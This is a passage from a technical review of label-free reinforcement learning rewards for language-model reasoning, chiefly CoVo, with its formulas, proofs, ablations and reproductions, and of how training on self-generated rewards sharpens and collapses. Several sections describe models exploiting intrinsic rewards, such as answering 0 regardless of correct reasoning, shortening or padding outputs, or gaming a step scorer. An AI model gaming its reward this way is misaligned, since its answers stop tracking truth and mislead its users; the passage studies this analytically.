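The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples, and α sets the sum's weight. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could give every example the same label.

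Models trained on ICM's labels performed about as well as models trained on gold labels at judging solutions to GSM8K problems and at TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because popular falsehoods might also have formed a coherent set. But when Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested ICM on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than chance. That preference is not a natural way for a model to divide poems into good and bad. ICM can bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model, but its score does not show whether that concept is the intended one.

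Asking a different model can expose some errors that one model repeats, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard's data, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

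Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one 3% of the time, so an answer they share is right about 94% of the time. If they are instead both wrong on 20% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they agree on the right answer for 60% of the questions and on a wrong one for 12%, so an answer they share is right 83% of the time.

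## A training reward built from consistency and volatility, and its results

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each path, and CoVo gets it by averaging over all the paths that end in the same answer. Zhang and colleagues chose to average because the scores of a single path are noisy. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The policy samples 16 paths, and the program sorts them into answer groups.
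2. The program computes the distance matrix of every path, and from it the path's consistency and volatility.
3. It combines the scores within each answer group into one group reward, which every path in the group receives.
4. It adds a curiosity term, which it computes separately for each path.

Zhang and colleagues define two versions of the group reward. For a group of n paths τ_1 to τ_n, the linear version is the mean consistency minus the mean volatility:

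$$r^{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathrm{Con}(\tau_i) - \mathrm{Vol}(\tau_i)\right)$$

The vector version, which they use in the main experiments, turns each path into an arrow in the plane. The arrow's length is the path's consistency and its angle, in radians, is the path's volatility. The reward is the length of the sum of the arrows, divided by n:

$$r^{V} = \frac{1}{n}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Con}(\tau_i)\left[\cos\mathrm{Vol}(\tau_i),\ \sin\mathrm{Vol}(\tau_i)\right]\right\|$$

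The four paths from the earlier example ended in 12, 15, 15 and 9. The path ending in 12, the correct answer, had a consistency and a volatility of 0.5. Suppose the others have these scores:

| Final answer | Consistency | Volatility | Linear reward | Vector reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 15 (two paths) | 1 and 0.75 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.848 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

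For the answer 15, the two arrows are (1, 0) and (0.658, 0.360). Their sum has length 1.697, and half of that is 0.848. Both versions give the highest reward to 15, which the model favoured before reasoning. The number of paths in a group does not directly affect the reward, so a single path ending in 9 could have received a higher reward than the two paths ending in 15 if its consistency had been 1.

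### What the vector formula measures

Write C_i for the consistency of path i and V_i for its volatility. The squared length of the sum is then

$$\sum_{i} C_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} C_i C_j\cos(V_i - V_j).$$

The reward depends on volatility only through differences between paths in the group. The reward for a group of one path therefore equals that path's consistency, whatever its volatility. The same is true of any group whose paths all have the same volatility, because adding a constant to every angle rotates the arrows without changing the length of their sum.

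Suppose each path has ten states. In one group, the model favours another answer for the first five states of every path and the path's own answer for the last five. In a second group, the order is reversed. The first group has a volatility of 0.4 and a linear reward of 0.1, while the second has a volatility of 0.9 and a linear reward of −0.4. The vector reward is 0.5 for both groups.

Volatility has little effect even when it varies within a group. The sum of the arrows can't be longer than their combined length, so the reward is at most the mean consistency. All volatilities lie between 0 and 1, so every arrow is within half a radian of the direction halfway between those angles. Each arrow then contributes at least cos(0.5), or 0.878, of its length in that direction, which gives

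$$0.878\,\overline{\mathrm{Con}} \;\le\; r^{V} \;\le\; \overline{\mathrm{Con}},$$

where the bar denotes the mean over the group. Volatility can therefore lower the reward by at most about 12%.

The typical effect is probably much smaller. If the paths in a group have equal consistency and their volatilities have a standard deviation of σ, the reduction is roughly σ²/2. On MATH-500, the standard deviation of volatility was 0.238 for right answers and 0.117 for wrong ones. If the spread within answer groups is similar, the formula lowers the reward by about 2.8% for right answers and 0.7% for wrong ones. A volatility term is meant to do the opposite, although both reductions are tiny compared with the gap in consistency.

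### The proofs of monotonicity and robustness

Zhang and colleagues argue that the vector reward behaves like the linear one, rising with consistency and falling with volatility. They are right about consistency. Any two volatilities differ by less than one radian, so the cosines in the formula are all positive, and a more consistent path always raises the reward.

The claim about volatility needs an extra assumption. If the volatility of path i rises by Δv, the sign of the change in the reward depends on terms of the form

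$$-\,C_i C_j\,\sin\left(V_i - V_j + \tfrac{\Delta v}{2}\right)\sin\left(\tfrac{\Delta v}{2}\right).$$

The proof assumes that V_i − V_j + Δv/2 is positive, on the grounds that a change in volatility that moves a path away from its group tends to be large. This is reasonable for a path that moves away from the others, but a path can also move towards them. Suppose two paths each have a consistency of 0.8, with volatilities of 0.1 and 0.6. Their vector reward is 0.8 × cos(0.25), or 0.775. If the first path's volatility rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the vector reward rises to 0.8, while the linear reward falls from 0.45 to 0.2. If a group has only one path, its volatility has no effect on the vector reward.

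The robustness proof concerns a path with abnormally high consistency, which could occur by chance in a group with a wrong answer. Raising one path's consistency by Δc raises the linear reward by Δc/n, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it raises the vector reward by no more than that. The proof is correct, but the difference is usually small. For a small Δc, the vector reward rises by Δc/n times the cosine of the angle between the path's arrow and the sum of the group's arrows. This cosine is 0.955 at an angle of 0.3 radians.

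A smaller rise in the reward also doesn't guarantee a smaller effect on training. The linear reward can range from about −1 to 1, while the vector reward can range only from 0 to 1, and the training algorithm rescales rewards before using them.

The vector formula protects the reward against unusual volatility. Suppose four paths each have a consistency of 0.8 and a volatility of 0.1, and one path's volatility then rises to 0.9. The linear reward falls from 0.7 to 0.5, while the vector reward falls only from 0.8 to 0.753. But the vector reward is stable because the formula mostly ignores volatility, so it is equally insensitive when high volatility is a sign of a real problem.

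### One reward for every path in an answer group

All paths in an answer group receive the same group reward, so the reward can't separate sound reasoning from lucky reasoning that reaches the same answer. Suppose two paths end in 12 with equal volatility. One is sound and has a consistency of 0.9, while the other makes two errors that cancel out and has a consistency of 0.3. Both receive 0.6, which is a third less than the sound path would have received alone and twice what the lucky one would have.

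This weakens one argument for CoVo. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may outperform gold rewards because a gold reward also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. CoVo also reinforces such reasoning whenever other paths reach the same answer. In effect, it scores answers, as a majority vote does, but ranks them mostly by the share of intermediate states that favoured them rather than by the number of paths that reach them.

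A simple alternative would be to score each path separately. This would keep the information about individual paths but add noise, and the published ablations don't include it.

### The curiosity term

As training proceeds, models tend to produce less varied solutions. If all 16 paths reach the same answer, the group reward has nothing left to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a reward for unexpected steps:

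$$r_{\mathrm{cur}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\left[-\frac{1}{|t_i|}\sum_{j}\log\pi_\theta(t_{i,j}\mid s_i, t_{i,<j}) \;-\; \ln\left(1 + \mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,U)\right)\right]$$

Here t_i is the step written after state s_i, |t_i| is its number of tokens, P_i is the model's token distribution for that step and U is the uniform distribution. The log π_θ term is large when the model assigned its own step a low probability. Averaged over many samples, this term is about equal to the token entropy, so CoVo adds a reward for the entropy that RENT penalises. The total reward is the unweighted sum of the group reward and r_cur.

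The KL part is a penalty meant to stop a few very improbable tokens from dominating the reward, but it probably has little effect. If P_i is the usual distribution over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the penalty is 2.56 when the model is certain of the next token and 2.48 when the entropy is 1. The penalty is therefore nearly constant over ordinary text, and the training algorithm removes constants when it normalises the rewards.

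Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the formula rather than the pseudocode. At least in its plain-text form, the pseudocode sums the log-probabilities without the minus sign, which would reward predictable steps.

The curiosity term is also the only part of the reward that differs between paths in the same answer group. Of the two paths ending in 12, the one with the more surprising wording would get the higher reward, and that could easily be the one that reached 12 by luck.

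### Two propositions about training

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification for rewarding intermediate states. They treat the reasoning s as a hidden variable between the prompt x and the answer y, and state the bound

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,x,y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(s\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{0}(s\mid x)\right),$$

where π_0 is the policy before training and r is a reward between 0 and 1, described as proportional to log π_θ(y | x, s). The right-hand side looks like the usual training objective, with a reward and a KL penalty. If the bound held, training on the reward would push up a lower limit on the probability of the answer.

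The formula can't hold as written. At the start of training the policy equals π_0, so the KL term is zero and the right-hand side is an average of nonnegative rewards. The left-hand side is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so the two sides are compatible only if the model is already certain of the answer.

The proof derives the bound with log π_θ(y | x, s) in place of r. For a fixed answer, that is a standard result from variational inference, a family of methods that optimise a lower bound on a quantity that is hard to compute. But CoVo's reward isn't a log-probability, because consistency uses only the ranking of the answers at each state. The corrected bound also applies to every answer, right or wrong, so it is no reason to expect training to favour the right one.

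The other proposition is that the time needed to raise the average gold reward by a fixed amount is at most proportional to 1/π_0(y | x), where y is the answer reached by the most consistent and least volatile paths. An answer with an initial probability of 1% could therefore take about ten times as long to learn as one that starts at 10%. Zhang and colleagues connect this to the view that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities a model already has.

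The proof assumes that the reward ranks this answer highest, that the answer is right, and that wrong answers rarely get above-average rewards. The last condition is very strict. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 40%, the goal is 50%, and the average reward is 0.5. The wrong answers with above-average rewards may then have a combined initial probability of at most 0.5%, and another factor shrinks this limit exponentially with training time. In the example with four paths, the wrong answer 15 had half the paths and the highest reward.

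The proof also treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for every output, and the reward as fixed, although CoVo's reward changes with every update. The proof shows how quickly a model would learn from a nearly perfect reward, but whether CoVo's reward is nearly perfect has to be tested by experiment.

### Training results

Zhang and colleagues trained three instruction-following models (Llama3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B) on the questions, but not the answers, from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a public collection of mathematics and reasoning problems. They trained each model for one pass through the data, with paths of up to 3,072 tokens and a KL weight of 0.0001.

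The training algorithm was Reinforce++, which resembles GRPO but in its standard form normalises advantages over a whole batch of prompts. When all 16 paths for a prompt agree, every path gets the maximum group reward. GRPO would give these paths zero advantage, but normalising over the batch would make their advantages positive, even if the shared answer was wrong. This problem does not arise if the training discards such prompts.

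They tested the models on four mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC-23 and Olympiad Bench), two benchmarks they class as commonsense (MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA) and one science benchmark (GPQA). The models wrote one path per question, taking the most probable token at each step. The averages in this table weight the seven benchmarks equally.

| Method | MATH-500: Llama 3B | MATH-500: Qwen 3B | MATH-500: Qwen 7B | Average: Llama 3B | Average: Qwen 3B | Average: Qwen 7B |
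|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.0 | 63.6 | 76.4 | 41.8 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| Untrained, with worked examples | 48.2 | 65.4 | 77.2 | 43.0 | 52.5 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, gold reward | 51.8 | 67.4 | 78.2 | 45.3 | 54.4 | 63.7 |
| Reinforce++, gold reward | 51.6 | 67.6 | 78.2 | 45.2 | 54.4 | 64.0 |
| EMPO | 51.2 | 67.4 | 78.0 | 45.3 | 54.0 | 63.4 |
| TTRL | 51.0 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 45.3 | 54.4 | 63.5 |
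| CoVo | 51.2 | 68.2 | 78.4 | 45.6 | 55.0 | 64.0 |

CoVo clearly improved the models. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.6 points, although putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 1.8 points. CoVo also matched gold rewards, which supports the claim in Zhang and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 paper. But gold rewards added only about two to four points to average accuracy, so a difference between the two rewards would have been hard to detect.

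The differences between the trained models are too small to rank them. With Qwen2.5-3B, CoVo leads TTRL on MATH-500 by 0.4 points, or two of the 500 problems, while an accuracy of 68% has a standard error of about 2 points. Testing two models on the same problems allows a more precise comparison, but even if their results differed on only 50 problems, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points.

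AMC-23 has 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 points. CoVo leads TTRL on this benchmark by one problem with each Qwen model, and that difference accounts for more than 60% of CoVo's lead in both averages.

CoVo's small leads are frequent, which makes a better case for it. Across the three models and seven benchmarks, it beat TTRL in 18 of 21 comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. This would be strong evidence if the comparisons were independent, but all seven results for a model come from the same trained copy, so one lucky run could raise most of them together. The results include no repeated training runs that would help show whether this happened.

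MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, which makes it the best benchmark for detecting small differences. On it, CoVo beat TTRL by 0.8 points with the Llama model and by 0.3 with each Qwen model. It beat the untrained models, prompted with worked examples, by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 points. Because the training questions were mostly mathematical, these results suggest that CoVo did little harm to performance in other subjects and perhaps improved it slightly.

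Zhang and colleagues also report that CoVo's reward accuracy stayed high while Qwen2.5-3B was training, and was more stable than the accuracy of vote-based rewards. CoVo's reward is continuous, so comparing it with a gold reward of 1 or 0 requires a cut-off, and the result depends partly on which cut-off is chosen.

### What each part of the reward contributes

The ablations trained both 3B models with parts of the reward removed. These are averages over the seven benchmarks:

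| Reward | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 41.8 | 51.8 |
| Curiosity only | 36.1 | 47.1 |
| Linear only | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Vector only | 45.2 | 53.9 |
| Linear and curiosity | 45.4 | 54.1 |
| Vector and curiosity | 45.6 | 55.0 |

Training with the curiosity reward alone made both models worse. On GPQA, where guessing among four options would get 25%, the Llama model fell from 30.8% to 19.6% and the Qwen model from 29.7% to 23.4%. These scores are below chance, probably because the models often failed to give a usable answer. That makes sense for a reward that favours surprising text whether or not it solves the problem.

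The evidence that curiosity helps when combined with the group reward is weak. For the Llama model, adding it to the vector reward raised the average by 0.36 points, but this gain came entirely from solving one more AMC-23 problem, and the average over the other six benchmarks did not change. The Qwen model improved on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 0.4 points excluding AMC-23.

The vector reward did better than the linear one by about a point without curiosity, and by 0.2 and 0.8 points with it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to robustness against noisy paths. But the linear reward subtracts the full volatility, while the vector reward is never far from mean consistency, so a simpler explanation may be that volatility adds little useful information or even makes the reward worse. Training on mean consistency alone would test this, but the ablations don't include it.

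They also lack a control with random rewards, like the one Prabhudesai and colleagues ran for RENT, so it is unclear how much of CoVo's gain depends on the content of its reward.

### Diversity of solutions

Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the solutions were with three scores. Cosine similarity compares the meaning of solutions through numerical representations of their text. Entropy measures the variability of the tokens, and self-BLEU measures how much wording the solutions have in common. More diverse solutions have lower similarity, higher entropy and lower self-BLEU. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, the results were:

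| Training | Cosine similarity | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.892 | 0.150 | 0.688 |
| GRPO, gold reward | 0.938 | 0.033 | 0.920 |
| TTRL | 0.914 | 0.065 | 0.927 |
| CoVo | 0.911 | 0.082 | 0.789 |

Of the three training methods, CoVo produced the most diverse solutions on 18 of 21 measurements across the seven benchmarks. It still reduced diversity compared with the untrained model. On every benchmark, entropy fell by between a fifth and a half, and self-BLEU rose.

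Zhang and colleagues credit the curiosity term for the diversity. It is the obvious explanation, but its contribution is unknown because they report no diversity scores for a model trained on the group reward alone. All three scores also measure text, so different wordings of the same method can raise them.

### An independent test

CoVo did much worse in a comparison by another group. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, trained four models on a set of about 14,000 mathematics problems called DAPO-14K, using GRPO. They reproduced CoVo, TTRL and seven other label-free methods, from the official code where it existed. They chose the best checkpoint of each run on a validation set with known answers, and averaged accuracy over 16 sampled paths per problem. Five of their eight benchmarks were mathematical, and the others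 covered science, general knowledge and programming. The average scores were:

| Model | Untrained | CoVo | TTRL | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 11.9 | 14.5 | 18.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 17.2 | 22.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.7 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 40.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.8 | 19.4 | 23.5 | 27.4 |

CoVo improved all four models, but by only 35–58% as much as TTRL did. On MATH500, it trailed TTRL by 8 to 15 points. On every model, it had the lowest average of the seven existing methods that compare paths, and it did worse than a certainty-based reward that uses the entropy of the whole path.

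Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between TTRL and CoVo, which is about four points on every model. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with TTRL five times, using different random samples, the standard deviation of a benchmark score averaged 0.69 points. Most of CoVo's original leads were smaller than that.

The two sets of results can be reconciled, because the original experiments might have missed a difference between the rewards. Their models had already learned to follow instructions and solve problems, and even gold rewards added only about 4.0 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-3B. In the later comparison, gold rewards added between 15 and 31 points on MATH-500, which left room for a weaker reward to fall behind.

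Some of the gap could also come from how CoVo was set up. Wang and colleagues replaced Reinforce++ with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. If all paths for a prompt agree, they all get the same group reward and only curiosity varies. GRPO would then scale up those differences into full-sized advantages, so the model would learn from such prompts only to write more surprising text. This would happen only if the reproduction kept both the curiosity term and those prompts, and it would do the most harm on easy questions. The baselines also sampled 16 extra paths per prompt for computing rewards. If CoVo took rival answers from these extra paths, the consistency of some paths would have been lower.

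Wang and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had less reason to tune the alternatives, but this applies equally to TTRL and CoVo. Their comparison covers more models than the original one and leaves more room for the methods' results to differ, so it is currently the better evidence on how TTRL and CoVo rank.

Their own method addresses a weakness it shares with CoVo, where a path's reward depends on the other paths in the sample. It samples a pool of 32 paths, computes each path's reward in up to 10,000 different groups of 16 drawn from the pool, and uses the expected advantage. With plain majority votes, this raised the averages from TTRL's 18.4, 27.0, 34.5 and 23.5 to 20.4, 28.9, 37.1 and 25.2. This should also work for CoVo, because the program could compute the distances to every answer in the pool once and reuse them, but nobody seems to have tried it.

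### Later rewards for reasoning steps

Several later methods also reward the steps of a path without answer labels, although they aren't direct extensions of CoVo. *iReasoner* (2026), which trains models that take both images and text, can tell apart paths within one answer group. It takes the paths that reach the most common answer and rewards each one for how well its intermediate claims agree with those of the others. To make the comparison possible, it asks the model for steps in a fixed format, so that the second step of one path plays a similar role to the second step of another. It then multiplies the reward by

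$$\rho = \left(\frac{\text{paths with the most common answer}}{\text{all paths}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where γ is a constant of zero or more. With 8 of 16 paths in the group and γ equal to 1, the reward is halved.

If most paths to an answer are sound, this reward should favour them over a path that reaches the answer by luck and makes unusual claims. But paths that share a misconception will also share the claims that follow from it. A correct solution by an unusual method would also score poorly.

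*SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of the reasoning and ignores the answers. A separate model converts each step into a list of numbers, and the method then builds a graph whose nodes are kinds of reasoning step and whose links are the moves between them. The reward is higher for a "small-world" graph, in which related steps form tight clusters and short routes connect the clusters. A model can't raise this reward by always giving the same answer, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the steps are true.

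*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a separate scorer for individual reasoning steps, using a language model's ability to evaluate solutions instead of human labels or known answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with this scorer gave 4% higher accuracy than training with a gold reward for the final answer. Policies quickly learned to exploit a similar scorer trained on labelled steps, but the unsupervised scorer was harder to exploit. Unlike CoVo's group reward, this approach gives each step its own score, but it requires training and running a second model.

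## Why training on internal signals sharpens existing beliefs and can collapse

When a model trains on its own signals, answers that are already probable earn reward, become more probable, and then earn reward more often. *Sharpening* is this concentration of the policy on already probable outputs. It raises accuracy on problems where the most probable answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong. *Collapse* is the phase of training in which the intrinsic reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

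### One update with the vote reward

He and colleagues derive sharpening from the usual objective, a reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. If π_k is the policy before the update and the penalty measures distance from π_k, the best possible new policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The vote reward r is 1 for paths that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The update therefore multiplies the probability of every majority path by the same factor, e^(1/β), and then rescales everything. If the majority answer has total probability p, its new probability is

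$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose β is 1, the majority answer has 40% of the probability, a second answer has 35%, and rare answers share the rest. If each round starts from the policy that the last one produced, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | Majority answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% |

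The calculation is the same whether or not the most common answer is right. If it is right, accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 93%. If the second most common answer is right, accuracy falls from 35% to 4%.

EMPO's frequency reward is gentler because both answers receive some reward. Under the same assumptions, with the remaining 25% split evenly among ten rare answers, the second answer first grows from 35% to 38% as the rare ones shrink. It starts to shrink in the third round, when the leading answer has 54%.

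In most training objectives, the penalty measures distance from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Because that reference stays fixed, a β of 1 would keep the majority answer's probability from rising above 64%, however long training continued. But the β values in use are much smaller. Holding the probability at 90% would take a β of about 0.38, nearly ten times the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. With β at 0.04, the optimal probability is within one part in a billion of 100%.

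### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues turn this calculation into a theorem about repeated training on one prompt. In each round, the program samples N paths, finds the majority answer and makes one update. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
2. Every update raises the probability of the majority answer.

The probability of the majority answer then converges to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. The policy converges to the initial policy restricted to paths with that answer:

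$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\pi_k(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)},$$

where the sum runs over all paths that end in the initial majority answer. Every other path ends with probability 0.

The second assumption is too weak for this conclusion. A probability that rises from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.475, with each increase half the previous one, keeps rising but never passes 0.5. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. The stated rate also applies only to full steps. If β is 1 and each update covers a tenth of the distance, the gap eventually shrinks by about 6% per update, compared with 63% for full steps.

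The first assumption requires many samples. He et al. tested it with 1,024 paths per round on four MATH500 problems. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps. Their main experiments used only eight paths. With so few, the 35% answer in the table would beat the 40% answer about 44% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, so early luck could decide which answer training reinforces.

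After TTRL training, single-path accuracy on MATH500 was much higher than the accuracy of the model's initial majority vote, although the theorem implies that the two should be equal. The theorem treats each problem separately, so it leaves out what training on one problem teaches the model about others. It also leaves out the cancellation of label errors across a batch that Wilson and colleagues describe.

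### Whether the theory covers CoVo

The theorem concerns majority voting. To extend it, He and colleagues write other intrinsic rewards in a common form:

$$r = \psi\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I} H(q_i, \pi_i)\right)$$

H is the cross-entropy between a chosen distribution q_i and the model's distribution π_i. The sum runs over tokens, or has a single term when the distribution is over final answers. σ is +1 or −1, and ψ is an increasing function. For self-certainty, q_i is uniform and σ is +1, so the reward grows as the model's distribution moves away from uniform. For the log-probability of a path, q_i puts all its weight on the token the model wrote, and σ is −1.

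They argue that rewards with σ = −1 rise with the model's own confidence, which creates the same feedback as the vote. They call this a proof sketch and say that self-certainty, which it excludes, needs a separate analysis.

Their overview of methods includes CoVo, but they don't list it among the rewards that fit the formula, and it isn't one of the five rewards they trained on. CoVo resembles the formula in that its distances are cross-entropies, but its consistency term counts how often one distance is the smallest, which isn't a function of their average. CoVo's reward also doesn't always rise with an answer's probability, since a single path ending in 9 can get a higher reward than two paths ending in 15, and its curiosity term rewards improbable text.

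The claim that all intrinsic rewards lead to sharpening is unproven for CoVo. Some sharpening still seems likely, because an update that raises the probability of an answer should also make that answer more likely given a partial solution. But CoVo would sharpen towards the answer that partial solutions make most likely, which need not be the majority answer.

### The rise and fall of accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with eight paths per problem and no KL penalty. At first, the vote reward matched or outperformed gold rewards on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, the vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark accuracy fell.

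They then varied the settings to see whether better tuning would prevent this:

- **Sampling temperature.** Lower values, which make sampling less random, led to earlier instability. A higher value delayed the decline but lowered peak accuracy.
- **Paths per problem.** Training with 32 paths collapsed within 180 steps and training with 16 within 220, while eight or fewer lasted for the whole pass through the data.
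- **Reuse of samples.** Splitting each batch of 64 into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps. A single update per batch was the most stable.
- **KL penalty.** A weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

Sampling more paths probably hastens collapse because a vote over more paths picks the model's most likely answer more reliably, so training reinforces the same answer more consistently. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

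The form of the collapse depended on the reward. Models trained on majority voting or self-certainty declined slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole path made answers shorter and shorter, because each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. At an average probability of 0.9 per token, a path of 20 tokens has probability 0.12 and a path of 100 tokens has probability 0.00003.

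The two entropy-based rewards, one of which was the average log-probability of the tokens, led to repetition. Suppose a solution of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5. Adding 300 tokens of repeated text with an entropy of 0.02 lowers the average to 0.14, so the padded solution earns a better score. Agarwal and colleagues used a sum instead of an average, which should favour short answers.

He and colleagues also trained on single problems to see whether the early gains came from correcting errors. They took 25 MATH500 problems and trained a separate copy of the model on each one for 100 epochs, rewarding the average log-probability. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the answer that was already most probable more probable. The outcome depended mostly on whether the highest-scoring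 of the eight paths was usually right.

### Answering zero to everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) state in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that training on majority votes helps only if the vote is more accurate than a single path at every step. Sharpening shrinks this advantage. In the table above, if the majority is right, the vote's lead over a single path falls from 60 percentage points to 7 after three rounds.

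They also observed that long training can end with the model giving the same answer to every problem. The theorem doesn't predict this. If training sharpened the model's beliefs about each problem separately, the model would still give different answers to different problems, and many of those answers would be right.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions with vote rewards. In one, the model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the correct maximum speed of a wheel, τ₀/k, and again answers 0. Both responses earn the full reward because all the other paths also end in 0. The model can evidently still solve these problems, but its final answers no longer follow from its reasoning.

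An experiment by He and colleagues had a similarly extreme result. They sampled eight paths for each of 1,024 prompts, took one vote per prompt, and made 1,024 updates without renewing the votes. The vote reward reached its maximum of 1, while accuracy on all three test benchmarks fell to zero. They say this confirms that repeated updates reach the predicted optimum. But the theorem doesn't cover unseen problems, and sharpening the model's existing preferences on those problems would not have removed every correct answer.

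According to He and colleagues' summary, *No Free Lunch* (2025) offers an explanation based on entropy. Early in training, models gain by learning the expected output format. Later, the reward suppresses the uncertain transitional words that help a model to reason, and accuracy falls. He and colleagues object that base models (models without further training to follow instructions or solve problems) start with higher entropy than fine-tuned ones but collapse sooner. This shows that entropy alone can't predict which models will collapse sooner, though losing those words could still harm a given model.

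### More problems, less stability

Collapse depends strongly on how many different problems the training set contains. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model exploited the reward. Three repeated runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems gave the same result.

Training used each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest set of 16,384, so the collapse can't come from repeating problems too often. Training on the small sets didn't collapse even when the labels were bad. In one run, the majority answer was wrong at the start for nearly all of the 32 problems, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

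He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems causes only local overfitting, while training on a large one changes the policy as a whole. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training on 512. A factor of two seems too small to fully explain why training stays stable in one case and collapses in the other.

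### Coupling between problems

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a mechanism based on the model parameters that all problems share. Some changes to these parameters push every answer in the same direction, for example by making the model prefer short answers or a particular number. Such a change can earn reward from every problem, while a problem-specific change earns it from only one.

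The simplest version of Ding's model has N problems with two possible answers, + and −. For problem i, the policy answers + with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z_i)). The number z_i has a part specific to the problem and a shared part:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here v is the shared bias and λ is how strongly it affects each problem. With three samples per problem and a vote reward, the average push on z for a single problem is proportional to

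$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so each problem moves towards its current favourite. With learning rate η, training all the problems together gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F},$$

where the bar denotes the average over all problems. The first term is ordinary sharpening, which slows down as N grows because training visits each problem less often. The second is the shared push, whose strength does not depend on N.

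Suppose the model answers + with probability 0.6 on half the problems and 0.4 on the other half. The pushes cancel, and the shared bias stays at zero. If a chance fluctuation then adds 0.1 to every z, the push becomes 0.058 on the first half and −0.037 on the second. The average push is now positive, so the bias grows. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same fluctuation produces pushes of 0.068 and −0.076, so the average is negative and the bias shrinks. A population like this one amplifies a shared bias while its probabilities lie between about 0.21 and 0.79.

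Collapse therefore depends on a race. Sharpening eventually makes each problem confident enough to resist the bias, but it takes longer when there are more problems, which gives the bias more time to grow. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G},$$

where δ is the size of the initial fluctuation and G is a number that falls as the model's initial confidence rises. In simulations, the numerator was effectively about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and initial probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, G is 0.51 and the formula gives about 510 problems, close to the 536 in the simulation.

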